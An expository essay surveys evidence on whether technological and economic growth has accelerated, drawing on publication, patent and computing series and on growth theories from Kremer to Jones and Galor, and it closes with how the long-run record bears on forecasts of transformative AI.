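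Worldwide, growth in demand has usually outweighed the savings from better technology. The United Nations' *Trends in Resource Use* concludes that rising incomes and populations had this effect over the past half century. This doesn't show that efficiency caused the extra demand, since incomes would have risen for other reasons too. But data on material use combine changes in technology, population and spending, so their growth rate alone can't be used to tell how fast technology improved.

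## Counts of publications, patents and technical performance

Counts of papers and patents and measures of machine performance are better proxies for technological capacity than the weight of materials, but the evidence they provide for acceleration is mixed. The stock of scientific papers grew faster in the mid-nineteenth century than it has since. US patents have grown roughly exponentially for more than a century. Computing improved slowly until the 1940s and extremely fast afterwards.

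None of these series measures knowledge directly. Researchers can split one result into several papers. A patent is a legal right that covers a single invention, so a company can't patent a jet engine but can patent many of its parts. The series also use different units, so if the percentage growth rate for computing is ten times the rate for science, that doesn't mean computing has advanced ten times as fast. One can still ask whether each series has sped up.

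### Scientific publications

Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered the measurement of science, described its growth with the rule that "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows". He meant that the number of papers added each year is proportional to the number that already exist, which is growth at a constant percentage rate rather than hyperbolic growth. He also considered an S-shaped curve, with growth slowing as science ran short of people and money.

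Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested these ideas on four large publication databases, the oldest of which starts in 1665. They found that the cumulative number of publications had grown by an average of 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. For all publications together, a single exponential fitted better than an S-shaped curve, but several exponentials joined end to end fitted far better than either.

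| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| After 1952 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

The growth rate rose in the early nineteenth century, fell during a period of depressions and world wars, and then recovered to just below its earlier peak. The stock of papers grew about 14-fold between 1881 and 1952. If science had followed the growth equation with an acceleration exponent (B) of 0.55, Roodman's estimate for world output, its growth rate would have more than quadrupled over those years.

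The first acceleration was probably larger than the table suggests, because a running total that starts near zero grows quickly at first, which inflates the earliest growth rate. If scientists had published the same number of papers every year from 1665, the total would still have grown by between 1.5% and 2% a year from 1675 to 1809. The evidence for that period is also thin, because only one of the databases covers the years before 1800, and Bornmann and colleagues filled in the missing years for the other three statistically.

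An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, also called *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014), instead found three phases, with the growth rate tripling from each to the next. This is not strong evidence of super-exponential growth, because the study measured the growth of science partly by counting the older works that modern papers cite. That method misses works that are no longer cited, so it exaggerates growth towards the present. The study's direct count of papers in the Web of Science database grew by only 2.96% a year from 1980 to 2012.

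It is also doubtful that more papers mean proportionally more discoveries. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of over 40,000 scientists, which found that the number of papers per scientist, adjusted for shared authorship, did not increase over the twentieth century. The growth in papers therefore came mainly from an increase in the number of scientists, so a count of papers is closer to a measure of research effort than of results.

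### Patents and their building blocks

The US Patent Office gives each patent codes for the technologies that make it new. One code covers the use of high-temperature superconductors in measuring and testing. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents, so the codes are consistent over two centuries. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) uses them to study patents from 1790 to 2010.

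For the first 80 years, the numbers of patents, codes and distinct combinations of codes all grew exponentially. Some of this growth came from inventors rushing to patent things that already existed. After about 1870, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations kept appearing at a steady rate of about 0.6 per patent. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had a single code, compared with about 12% now.

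Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now consists almost entirely of combining existing technologies, and that there are far more possible combinations than anyone could use up. They acknowledge that most would be useless, so the number of possible combinations is a poor guide to how fast useful inventions will arrive. The number of new combinations per patent has also held steady at 0.6, so new combinations have grown no faster than patents.

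### Hyperbolic growth from combining ideas

If inventions are combinations of older ones, that could explain super-exponential growth, because the number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of things to combine. Ten items make 45 pairs, or 1,023 groups of any size. Twenty items make 190 pairs, or more than a million groups of any size.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, started from an equation based on the biologist Stuart Kauffman's theory of the "adjacent possible", the set of things one step away from what already exists:

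next M = M + A₁ × M + A₂ × (number of pairs) + A₃ × (number of triples) + …

Here M is the number of existing items, and each A is the share of groups of that size that produce something new in one step. If only pairs produce new items, the number of new items per step is roughly proportional to M², so the growth rate is proportional to M and growth is hyperbolic with B = 1. If groups of every size produce new items, growth is faster. Bellina and colleagues chose a different version of the equation for each series.

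| Series | What combines | Resulting growth | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population since 1000 | Pairs of people | Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 2084 |
| World output since 700 | Output and population | Hyperbolic, B = 0.5 | 2048 |
| US patents | Technology codes, in groups of any size | Exponential in the number of codes | None |

The argument for population is weak. Bellina and colleagues justify counting pairs by saying that reproduction involves two people, but a population twice as large has about twice as many couples, not four times as many. Kremer's suggestion that people exchange ideas would be a better reason for counting pairs. The curve Bellina and colleagues fitted also adds about 120 million people a year at today's population, much more than the actual increase of 75 million, though they regard the two figures as consistent.

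The date for output is close to Roodman's 2047, but this is probably a coincidence. Bellina and colleagues give world output in 2018 as 3.4 million billion dollars, or $3,400 trillion, which is 30 to 40 times too high. If the unit is dollars, not billions of dollars, dividing 3.4 million by the 169 countries in their data gives about $20,100, a plausible average income per person. So they seem to have added up each country's income per person instead of its total output. Such a sum gives Luxembourg the same weight as India regardless of population, and adding a country to the database raises it.

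For patents, the equation is

new patents per new code = e^(βC)

where C is the number of codes and β is a constant. If the number of codes rises by the same amount each year, patents grow at a constant percentage rate. Bellina and colleagues report roughly this pattern, with codes increasing linearly until 1980 and patents growing exponentially since about 1900. Their account of the codes is hard to square with that of Youn and colleagues, who found that about 150,000 of today's 161,000 codes already existed by the late nineteenth century. With only 11,000 codes added since, the fitted equation would allow the number of patents to rise by only about 60%, and it has risen many times over.

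*On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) avoids a singularity in another way, by assuming that inventors use older inventions less. If this effect is strong enough, a model that would otherwise reach infinity grows exponentially. Combination can therefore produce hyperbolic or exponential growth, depending on which groups count and how quickly inventions fall out of use. Nobody has measured either independently, so a good fit to any one series is little evidence for the mechanism.

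### Computing since 1850

Computing is the clearest case of a technology whose growth rate has risen. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) compiles the speed and price of 253 methods and machines, from pencil-and-paper calculation to the personal computers of 2006. Computers in 2006 were about 2 trillion times as fast as hand calculation, and the inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computation had fallen by a factor of 7 trillion.

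These devices are hard to compare because they did different jobs. Nordhaus measured the early machines by addition speed, those of the mid-twentieth century by formulas that included memory and multiplication, and later ones by standard sets of test programs, and then linked these measures. As a check, a colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person on this test and 410 billion times as fast on the linked index, which is good agreement over such a range.

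The next table converts Nordhaus's estimates into yearly growth in the computing power that a dollar buys.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 |
| After 1995 | 84% | 1.1 |

The early growth rate is uncertain because Nordhaus had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. A simpler comparison of typical machines gives growth of around 3% a year before the 1940s, similar to the economy as a whole. The change that followed was too large for a threefold error to hide. The best date for this change is 1944, when engineers were replacing mechanical parts with electronic ones.

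After that, the rate fell for three decades, then jumped again in the mid-1980s. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The pattern looks more like two upward steps than a smooth acceleration, although a smooth curve fitted to the whole period would still bend upwards.

The growth rate rose only 20- to 30-fold while computing power per dollar rose 7 trillion-fold, which corresponds to a B of about 0.1. With Roodman's B of 0.55, the growth rate would have risen more than ten-million-fold.

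### How close the competing curves are

Nagy and colleagues found acceleration in six measures of information technology, using data that went back to the nineteenth century for five of them. They kept only the record-breaking machines, so the trend follows the best performance available at each date. They also allowed errors in neighbouring years to be correlated.

They compared their curves using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. Including the constants for the errors, the model with two exponentials joined at a break has six, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the single exponential has four. The two joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the hyperbola scored better than the double exponential on four.

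Nagy and colleagues thought these differences were much too small to rank the three accelerating curves, and that the date at which the hyperbola reaches infinity was too uncertain to be useful. They also doubted that the two joined exponentials would predict well, despite their good scores, because the trend could break again.

### Technologies that improve at a constant rate

Most technologies show no such acceleration over the periods for which there are data. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of 53 technologies and found that many had fallen exponentially, each at its own rate. They modelled the logarithm of cost as

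log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock

where μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology improves. The shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they go. Farmer and Lafond tested this by pretending not to know the later data and forecasting it from the earlier data, and the model predicted the size of its own errors well.

The rates vary widely between technologies. The price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of 2,330 between 1956 and 2013, but the decline slowed, from an implied rate of about 16% a year before 1980 to about 10% a year afterward.

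These findings are consistent with those for computing. Many of the 53 series have only 15 or 20 observations, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that constant exponential improvement may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. If a technology initially improved by 10% a year and accelerated with the B of 0.1 calculated above for computing, its growth rate would rise to only about 12% after 20 years, and ordinary price fluctuations would easily hide that change. Short series with a constant trend therefore rule out strong acceleration but not the weak acceleration found in computing.

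A constant rate of improvement over time may also depend on growing production. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that total grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially over time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, found that forecasts based on Wright's law and on time alone performed almost equally well, because production had usually grown exponentially. The data therefore can't show whether costs would keep falling at the same rate if production stopped growing.

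### Kurzweil's double exponential

The futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for accelerating technology. He argued that the rate of exponential growth in computing was itself growing exponentially, and charted the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy from 1900 onwards. Some equations in his book *The Singularity Is Near* can reach infinity in a finite time, but he preferred the double exponential, which stays finite.

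Kurzweil was right that computing sped up over the twentieth century. But a double exponential requires a steadily rising growth rate, and in Nordhaus's figures the rate fell from the 1950s to the early 1980s. The machines on such a chart also depend on who chooses them. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, Kurzweil's list of sources for the chart, includes a magazine article, an Army history and several online chronologies. These are reasonable sources for a machine's speed, but they contain no rule for which machines to include. Nagy and colleagues reduced this problem by using only record-breakers, and also found acceleration.

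A more serious objection is that computing is an unusual technology, which people chose to chart because it was improving so fast. A similar chart of coal prices would be flat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* accepts that exponential trends are surprisingly common but criticises writers who extend them to almost everything. One book it quotes treats nearly all of medicine as an information technology that must therefore improve exponentially.

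Whether growth appears super-exponential can depend as much on the measure as on the technology. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of small arms, found no exponential or super-exponential trend in the energy of arrows, crossbow bolts and bullets over ten centuries, but found that a composite measure of the same weapons rose super-exponentially for 800 years. The study derived the formula for that measure from historical data while looking for a regular trend, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if the measure had been chosen in advance.

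Kurzweil also used lists of milestones in the history of life and technology, where the choice of events is a much bigger problem. One list drawn from his work and that of the physicist Theodore Modis has 27 events, from the formation of the Milky Way to the internet. The gaps between events shrink towards the present, and earlier researchers found that the rate of milestones followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029.

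The list has two to four events in each tenfold stretch of time (10 billion to 1 billion years ago, 1 billion to 100 million, and so on down to 100 years ago). Picking about three events from each stretch produces a hyperbola that reaches infinity near the date of the list, whatever actually happened. People know recent history in more detail, so they could easily do this without noticing. The grouping of events is also arbitrary. The list counts radio, cars, aircraft and modern physics as one milestone, and separating them would make the early twentieth century look several times as eventful.

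The singularity dates reflect this arbitrariness. Bellina and colleagues refitted the list and got 2058, plus or minus 18 years. A similar list by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2016, which had already passed. They attributed this to where they had ended the data. Modis himself came to reject the idea of a singularity in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) and *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a critique of long-term technological forecasting, cites both.

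### Steady progress from rising research effort

A constant rate of improvement can hide a large change in what it costs to achieve. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whose findings the OECD summarises, calculated that the research effort behind these doublings had grown nearly 20-fold. They measured how productive research is by writing

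growth rate = research productivity × research effort

If research effort rises 20-fold while the growth rate stays the same, research productivity must fall by 95%. Over 50 years, effort would grow by about 6% a year and productivity would halve about every 12 years.

Moore's law therefore depended on companies continually expanding their research. On these figures, each doubling took about 13% more research than the last. If companies had kept their research constant, and only the total amount of work mattered, each doubling would have taken about 13% longer than the last. Progress would have continued at a falling growth rate, with the doubling time rising from two years to between six and seven after ten doublings.

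This complicates the argument that better technology produces faster growth by making further inventions easier. Chip technology was improving rapidly, but each further percentage improvement became harder. For growth to speed up, research effort would have had to rise faster than this difficulty. The essay *Scientific stagnation* treats such diminishing returns as one of the most plausible reasons why exponential growth in computing power might never lead to a technological singularity. Growth economists include the same finding in their models, where its effect depends on what makes research effort grow.

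The 95% fall may exaggerate the problem, because it counts only one result of the research. The technologist Henry Kressel, writing in the same OECD volume, agrees that doubling the number of transistors has become harder but doubts that this is the right measure of progress. Much chip research now aims to reduce energy use, for example, which a count of transistors doesn't capture. A broader measure of performance would probably show a smaller fall in research productivity. But it would show no fall at all only if performance had grown 20 times as fast at the end of the half century as at the start, and Nordhaus's figures for computing power per dollar show no acceleration close to that since the 1950s.

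## Theories of why growth accelerated and why it stopped accelerating

According to the leading theory of long-run acceleration, population growth once supplied more inventors, and their inventions fed a still larger population. This loop broke when richer people began having fewer children. The theory can reproduce both the acceleration and its end, but only if new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. Ideas did become harder to find in chip making, where companies needed ever more researchers to keep up a steady pace of improvement. If the theory uses one widely used modern estimate of how quickly this happens, it no longer produces the acceleration.

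### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started with an economy that depends on technology, people and land:

output = A × N^(1−τ) × land^τ

Here A is the level of technology, N is population, and τ (tau) is land's share, the percentage by which output rises when land increases by 1%. The amount of land is fixed, so output per person falls as population grows. If τ is one third, doubling the population without new technology cuts output per person by about a fifth.

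Kremer then assumed a Malthusian regime, in which extra output becomes extra people. When income rises above a certain level, population grows until crowding brings income back down. That level doesn't have to be bare physical subsistence, and it can differ between countries. With τ at one third, a better plough that raises output by 1% eventually supports 3% more people at the old income. More generally,

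growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / τ

The last part of the model concerns where technology comes from. Economists call ideas nonrival, because one farmer can copy another's method without stopping the other from using it. An invention also costs the same to develop whether ten people or ten million use it. Kremer supposed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions, which everyone can use. If each invention also improves technology by a given percentage, then

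growth rate of technology = g × N

where g measures how inventive each person is. Combining the two equations gives

growth rate of population = (g / τ) × N

This is the growth equation with an acceleration exponent (B) of 1, the form von Foerster and his students fitted in 1960, but with an economic explanation.

The model applies to everyone who can share ideas, not to each country separately. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it was better at using technology invented elsewhere. Populous countries such as China and India had low research output per person, and Kremer allowed that crowding might reduce inventiveness by making people poorer. But with τ at one third, a sudden rise in population would reduce the total number of inventions only if each person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income. In a Malthusian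 economy, income stays level in the long run, so this effect disappears.

The assumption of level income is hard to check against the world series described earlier, because the people who compiled them mostly assumed it too.

### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The simple model takes for granted that the next 1% improvement is always as easy as the last. Kremer relaxed this using a more general equation from the economist Charles Jones:

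growth rate of technology = g × N^ψ / A^(1−φ)

The exponent ψ (psi) describes the returns to having more researchers. It is 1 if twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, lower if they duplicate one another's work, and higher if they benefit from specialising and exchanging ideas. The exponent φ (phi) describes how much past ideas help with new ones. Percentage improvements never get harder if φ is 1, but if it is 0, each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. So 1−φ measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder.

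In a Malthusian economy, technology has to rise in proportion to N^τ to keep income level. Substituting this into the equation gives

B = ψ − (1−φ) × τ

Having more inventors raises B, while ideas becoming harder to find lowers it. This second effect is stronger when land matters more, because feeding the same number of extra people then takes a larger improvement in technology.

| Assumptions | ψ | 1−φ | τ | B |
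|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 0 | any | 1 |
| Each invention adds a fixed amount | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.67 |
| Kremer's own fitted values | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Modern estimate | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Modern estimate, less land | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Modern estimate with duplicated research | 0.75 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.08 |
| The same, less land | 0.75 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The modern estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, which also provided the previous section's figures on computer chips. They found that research productivity in the United States had fallen by about 5% a year since 1930, while technology improved by about 1.5% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a value for 1−φ of more than 3. A working-paper version puts it at 3.4, and Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses about 3. With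 a land share of one third, a value of 3 makes B zero, so population grows exponentially, while a value of 3.4 makes B slightly negative, so growth slows as population rises.

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that Kremer's model may no longer produce hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is based on more recent data. It also argues that the model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before industrialization, as in China's population boom after crops arrived from the Americas.

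Kremer got a much lower value for 1−φ because he inferred it from B = 1, which he took from the population data, and the assumption that in modern economies technology grows by 2% a year and population by 1%. Only one pair of values for ψ and φ satisfies both conditions. But his calculation assumes that the number of inventors grows no faster than population, while Bloom and colleagues calculate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years, or increase it by more than 5% a year, to keep growth constant. If so, ideas must have been getting harder to find much faster than Kremer supposed.

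The land share matters just as much. Kremer called one third a generous estimate, since landlords usually took less than half of a sharecropper's harvest and even very poor economies did some work besides farming. He also considered a version with capital and a land share of 0.1, which restores most of the acceleration. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate from English wage data points the other way. It corresponds to a τ of about 0.7, which would make B about −1.1 if 1−φ is 3, but it covers only one country.

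An estimate from twentieth-century American research is also weak evidence about Neolithic farmers. Estimates for single technologies run from 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 for one measure of corn yields. Crops are more relevant to pre-industrial economies, and most of the crop estimates are above 3, although one for cotton is below zero. Jones suspects that official figures miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. If formal laboratories partly replaced unrecorded tinkering, true research effort grew more slowly than the statistics show, and ideas have not become harder to find as quickly as the estimates imply.

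So the theory is compatible with strong acceleration, no acceleration, or Roodman's 0.55, which the last row of the table happens to match exactly. A good fit to the population series can't show which values are right. Kremer pointed out that B would also be 1 if population had no effect on invention (ψ = 0) and technological progress sped up on its own (φ = 4). He rejected this because technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War, and with φ at 4 its growth rate should have risen eightfold.

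### Five regions separated by rising seas

Kremer looked for a test that compared separate regions instead of relying on world population. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions and almost ended contact between them until about 1500. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have made faster technological progress.

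The table compares actual population densities in 1500 with those the simple model predicts. Kremer chose the model's one adjustable constant to match the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa).

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
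| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | about 0.001 | 0 | – |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the other four regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

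Those odds hold only if land area brings no other advantage. But a larger continent has more kinds of climate and more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, so it might have developed farming earlier even if the number of inventors made no difference. Five data points are too few to separate these explanations.

The model also fits the numbers poorly. Its predicted population density for the Americas is less than a sixth of the actual density. Kremer could raise the prediction to about 0.2 by starting with more people and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. The model matches the Old World only with a growth rate of 3.35% a year for each billion people, more than six times the slope of Kremer's regression on world population. At that rate, the Old World's 407 million people would have been growing by nearly 1.4% a year in 1500, when the world's actual growth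 rate was about 0.25%.

The comparison supports the weaker claim that very small, isolated groups struggle to keep and improve their technology. But it provides little evidence that growth was proportional to population among the hundreds of millions of people in the Old World.

### Reinvesting output in technology

Kremer's feedback loop works through population size. Roodman examined a broader loop, in which an economy invests part of its output in labour, capital, skills and technology.

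Suppose an economy has one unit of each input and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double its workers, machines and skills, which alone would double output. If it also doubles its technology, it gets twice as much from those inputs, so output quadruples. The economy can now invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 units to 6. The table continues Roodman's arithmetic for one more generation.

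| Generation | Units of each input | Output | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 times |
| 2 | 6 | 36 | 9 times |
| 3 | 42 | 1,764 | 49 times |

If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled each generation. Economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids the explosion by taking fixed growth rates for technology and labour as given. That keeps growth steady, but it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves, which is hard to believe. Roodman argues that the explosive version follows naturally once economists treat technology like any other investment.

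Growth in this example can explode even when ideas get harder to find, because the economy has more and more to spend on looking for them. This result is more optimistic than that of Kremer's formula, mainly because the example includes no fixed supply of land. The example also assumes that an economy can turn output into workers as readily as into machines.

Roodman then ran a longer simulation, with 100 million steps of ten minutes each, of an economy that began with many people and very little technology. Population fell at first because the economy could not support everyone. After about 500 years, almost nothing seemed to change until growth slowly became visible. Output then rose steeply within a few centuries.

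In another version he added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. The growing stock of resources made the explosion happen about a thousand years earlier. But once output took off, the economy consumed resources much faster than they recovered, and the collapse in resources brought output down too. The result depends on constants that never change, so people in the simulation can't switch to cleaner energy or use less water when supplies run short. The simulation shows that acceleration need not end in a smooth levelling-off, but it doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

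### Cities as engines of acceleration

A related theory explains acceleration by contact between people. In 2007, Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared cities of different sizes and found that wages, patents and economic output rose faster than population. They wrote this as

output = constant × N^b

with b at about 1.2 for many social and economic measures. A city twice as large therefore produces about 2.3 times as much, or 15% more per person. Crime and disease increase in the same way, while roads, cables and petrol stations grow more slowly than population. The researchers' explanation is that people in larger cities have more contacts, so ideas and infections both spread more easily.

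They went on to suppose that a city uses its output first to maintain its people and then to add more:

growth rate = (Y₀ / E) × N^(b−1) − R / E

Here Y₀ sets the level of resources, R is the cost of maintaining one person, and E is the cost of adding one. When maintenance is a small part of the total, growth is hyperbolic with B equal to b − 1, or about 0.2. The city must make a major innovation before it reaches the singularity. That innovation resets the constants and starts a new curve. The time available before each reset is proportional to 1/N^(b−1), so a city ten times as large has about 37% less time.

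Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, extend this argument to the whole planet. They suggest that the internet is turning the world into a single city, which will eventually need innovations faster than it can produce them and will collapse unless it gives up unlimited growth. They offer this as a possible reason astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

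They also calculate that with b between 1 and 2, a civilisation could in principle survive forever by innovating in time. This holds if each cycle adds a fixed number of people. But if each cycle multiplies the population by the same factor, the intervals shrink by a constant proportion and have a finite sum for any b above 1.

A more basic problem is that the evidence comes from comparing cities with one another. Large cities may be more productive because talented people and profitable firms move there, in which case making cities larger worldwide would raise productivity less than the comparison suggests. The growth equation also depends on spare resources leading to more people, a relationship that failed in the twentieth century.

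### Why extra income stopped producing extra people

Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts instantly to any improvement in technology. His fuller version limits the speed of adjustment, and this alone is enough to end the Malthusian regime. With τ at one third, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to keep income per person constant. When technology improves by 0.1% a year, population can easily grow by the required 0.3%. When technology improves by 1% a year, population has to grow by 3%, and beyond that families can hardly keep up even if they want to, so income per person begins to rise.

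Kremer also assumed that population growth increases with income while people are poor and decreases once they are rich. Parents with higher wages lose more income when they take time off work to raise children, and they may prefer to spend more on educating each child. The model thus produces a demographic transition, in which births fall and population growth slows once income passes a certain level, but largely because Kremer built this reversal into it.

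Scott Alexander's essay *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) argues that for most of history, more money meant more food, more people and therefore more inventors. This feedback weakened after the transition, because people used their extra income to live better and bought machines to do more of the work, but "tractors can't invent things". On this view, which Alexander developed from a conversation with Christiano, the industrial revolution changed the form growth took, from larger populations to higher incomes, without raising it above its long-run trend, which ended around 1960.

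The account fits the population figures well, since the growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s. It explains less about technology. Population has grown from 3.0 billion in 1960 to 8.3 billion, which means more potential inventors, so in Kremer's simple model technology should now be improving almost three times as fast as it was then. But Jones reports that productivity growth in the United States has been stable or falling, even though the number of researchers has grown much faster than population.

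Falling births therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and ideas must also have become harder to find. This is a problem for the theory as a whole, because the values of φ that best explain why technology stopped accelerating also imply little or no acceleration in the Malthusian era, unless land's share was small. Alternatively, φ may have changed, perhaps because people had already made the easiest discoveries, but then a single equation no longer describes all of history.

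### What happens to growth when population peaks

Jones's own theory, semi-endogenous growth, takes the difficulty of finding ideas as its starting point. If percentage improvements keep getting harder, a steady growth rate requires a steadily growing number of researchers. The share of people doing research can't rise above 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. This gives

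long-run growth of income per person = γ × population growth

where γ (gamma) is about one third on Jones's estimates. With population growing at 1% a year, income per person would grow by only about 0.3%.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. In a rough calculation, Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points of this to more education, 0.2 to a larger share of people having jobs, 0.7 to a larger share doing research, 0.3 to better use of people's talents and other resources, and only 0.3 to population growth. The last figure follows from the assumed value of γ. Every source except population has a ceiling. Average schooling, for example, rose from 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century and has since levelled off. Growth could therefore slow considerably well before population peaks.

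Women in many rich countries already have fewer than two children on average. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) models a lasting decline in world population. Each generation would have fewer researchers than the one before, so new ideas would dwindle and living standards would level off while the number of people fell towards zero. If technology started out growing by 1% a year and population shrank by 1% a year, income per person would end up 60–90% higher than today. If ideas did not get harder to find (φ = 1), it would still level off, but at 170% higher than today.

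If population stays constant instead of shrinking, people keep producing enough new ideas that, in Jones's theory, income rises without limit, though ever more slowly. Alexander expects growth to hold steady if population does, which is true only if φ is 1.

Oded Galor's unified growth theory is meant to explain the whole sequence, including the fall in births that Kremer assumed. In Galor and David Weil's 2000 version, a larger population makes technology improve faster, as in Kremer's model. Faster change makes education more valuable, because educated people cope better with new methods. Parents at first use rising incomes to have more children, but eventually choose to have fewer and educate them better. Those children then improve technology even faster, so a loop between education and technology replaces the one between population and technology.

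In this theory, gradual causes can also produce a fairly sudden take-off. While population is small, technology improves too slowly to make schooling worthwhile. Once population passes a threshold, that state becomes unstable and the economy moves to a new one. The result would look something like the step change that Garfinkel described, even though the population growth behind it had lasted for millennia. However, the theory does not specify the threshold in advance, so it is hard to test against a single world history.

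| Theory | If population levels off | If population keeps shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fully endogenous growth (φ = 1) | Income grows at a constant rate | Income levels off |
| Semi-endogenous growth (φ below 1) | Income grows more and more slowly | Income levels off at a lower level |
| Unified growth, Galor and Weil's version | Technology improves at a constant rate | Technology improves more slowly |

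Galor and Weil's prediction for a stable population depends on a fixed number of people with a fixed level of education improving technology by the same percentage each year. That is close to assuming φ = 1, which the evidence from Bloom and colleagues contradicts. Education could make up for this only if each generation were more capable than the last by a constant percentage. Jones finds essentially no evidence for that, since extra schooling raises people's productivity by a limited amount and they can spend only so many years on it. Unified growth theory is therefore a better account of why births fell than of what will sustain growth afterwards.

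The evidence since 1960 favours the semi-endogenous prediction that growth will slow, but the slowdown could be a long way off. Many talented people in China and India have only recently had the chance to do research, and women remain underrepresented among inventors, so the number of researchers could keep rising for decades after population peaks. Population decline might also end eventually, because groups that have large families would make up a growing share of later generations. Jones also considers the more radical possibility that machines could take over the work of finding ideas, in which case growth would no longer depend on the number of people.

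## Using the long-run record to forecast transformative AI

Growth might accelerate again if machines took over the work of finding ideas, but that possibility alone is not enough to estimate when this would happen or how likely it is. Some forecasters have tried to estimate both from the historical pattern, without first modelling what AI would do. The pattern is a good reason not to dismiss another large rise in growth rates, but it is not a reliable way to predict when one might come.

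In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) asked whether "explosive growth", meaning growth in gross world product (GWP) of more than 30% a year, was plausible this century. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that makes GWP grow by roughly 20–30% a year, and had put its probability at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson's question mattered to these forecasts because strong historical grounds for expecting growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would have ruled them out.

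### Extending the curve

In Roodman's series, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. Davidson notes that a naive extrapolation puts the next one, to 30%, within a few decades. If the same ratio had held, that rise would have taken about 40 years and finished in the 1940s, but growth has still not reached 30%.

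Roodman's equation is fitted to all the data and allows for chance. Davidson used it to calculate a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. He gives several reasons to discount these dates.

The main objection is that such models assume extra output leads to extra people, which stopped being true in leading economies around 1880. Davidson would trust these models again if AI systems could replace human workers, because an economy could then turn output into labour by building more of them. But the 2043 date rests on the assumption that this feedback is already operating, so it can't be used to predict when AI will restore it.

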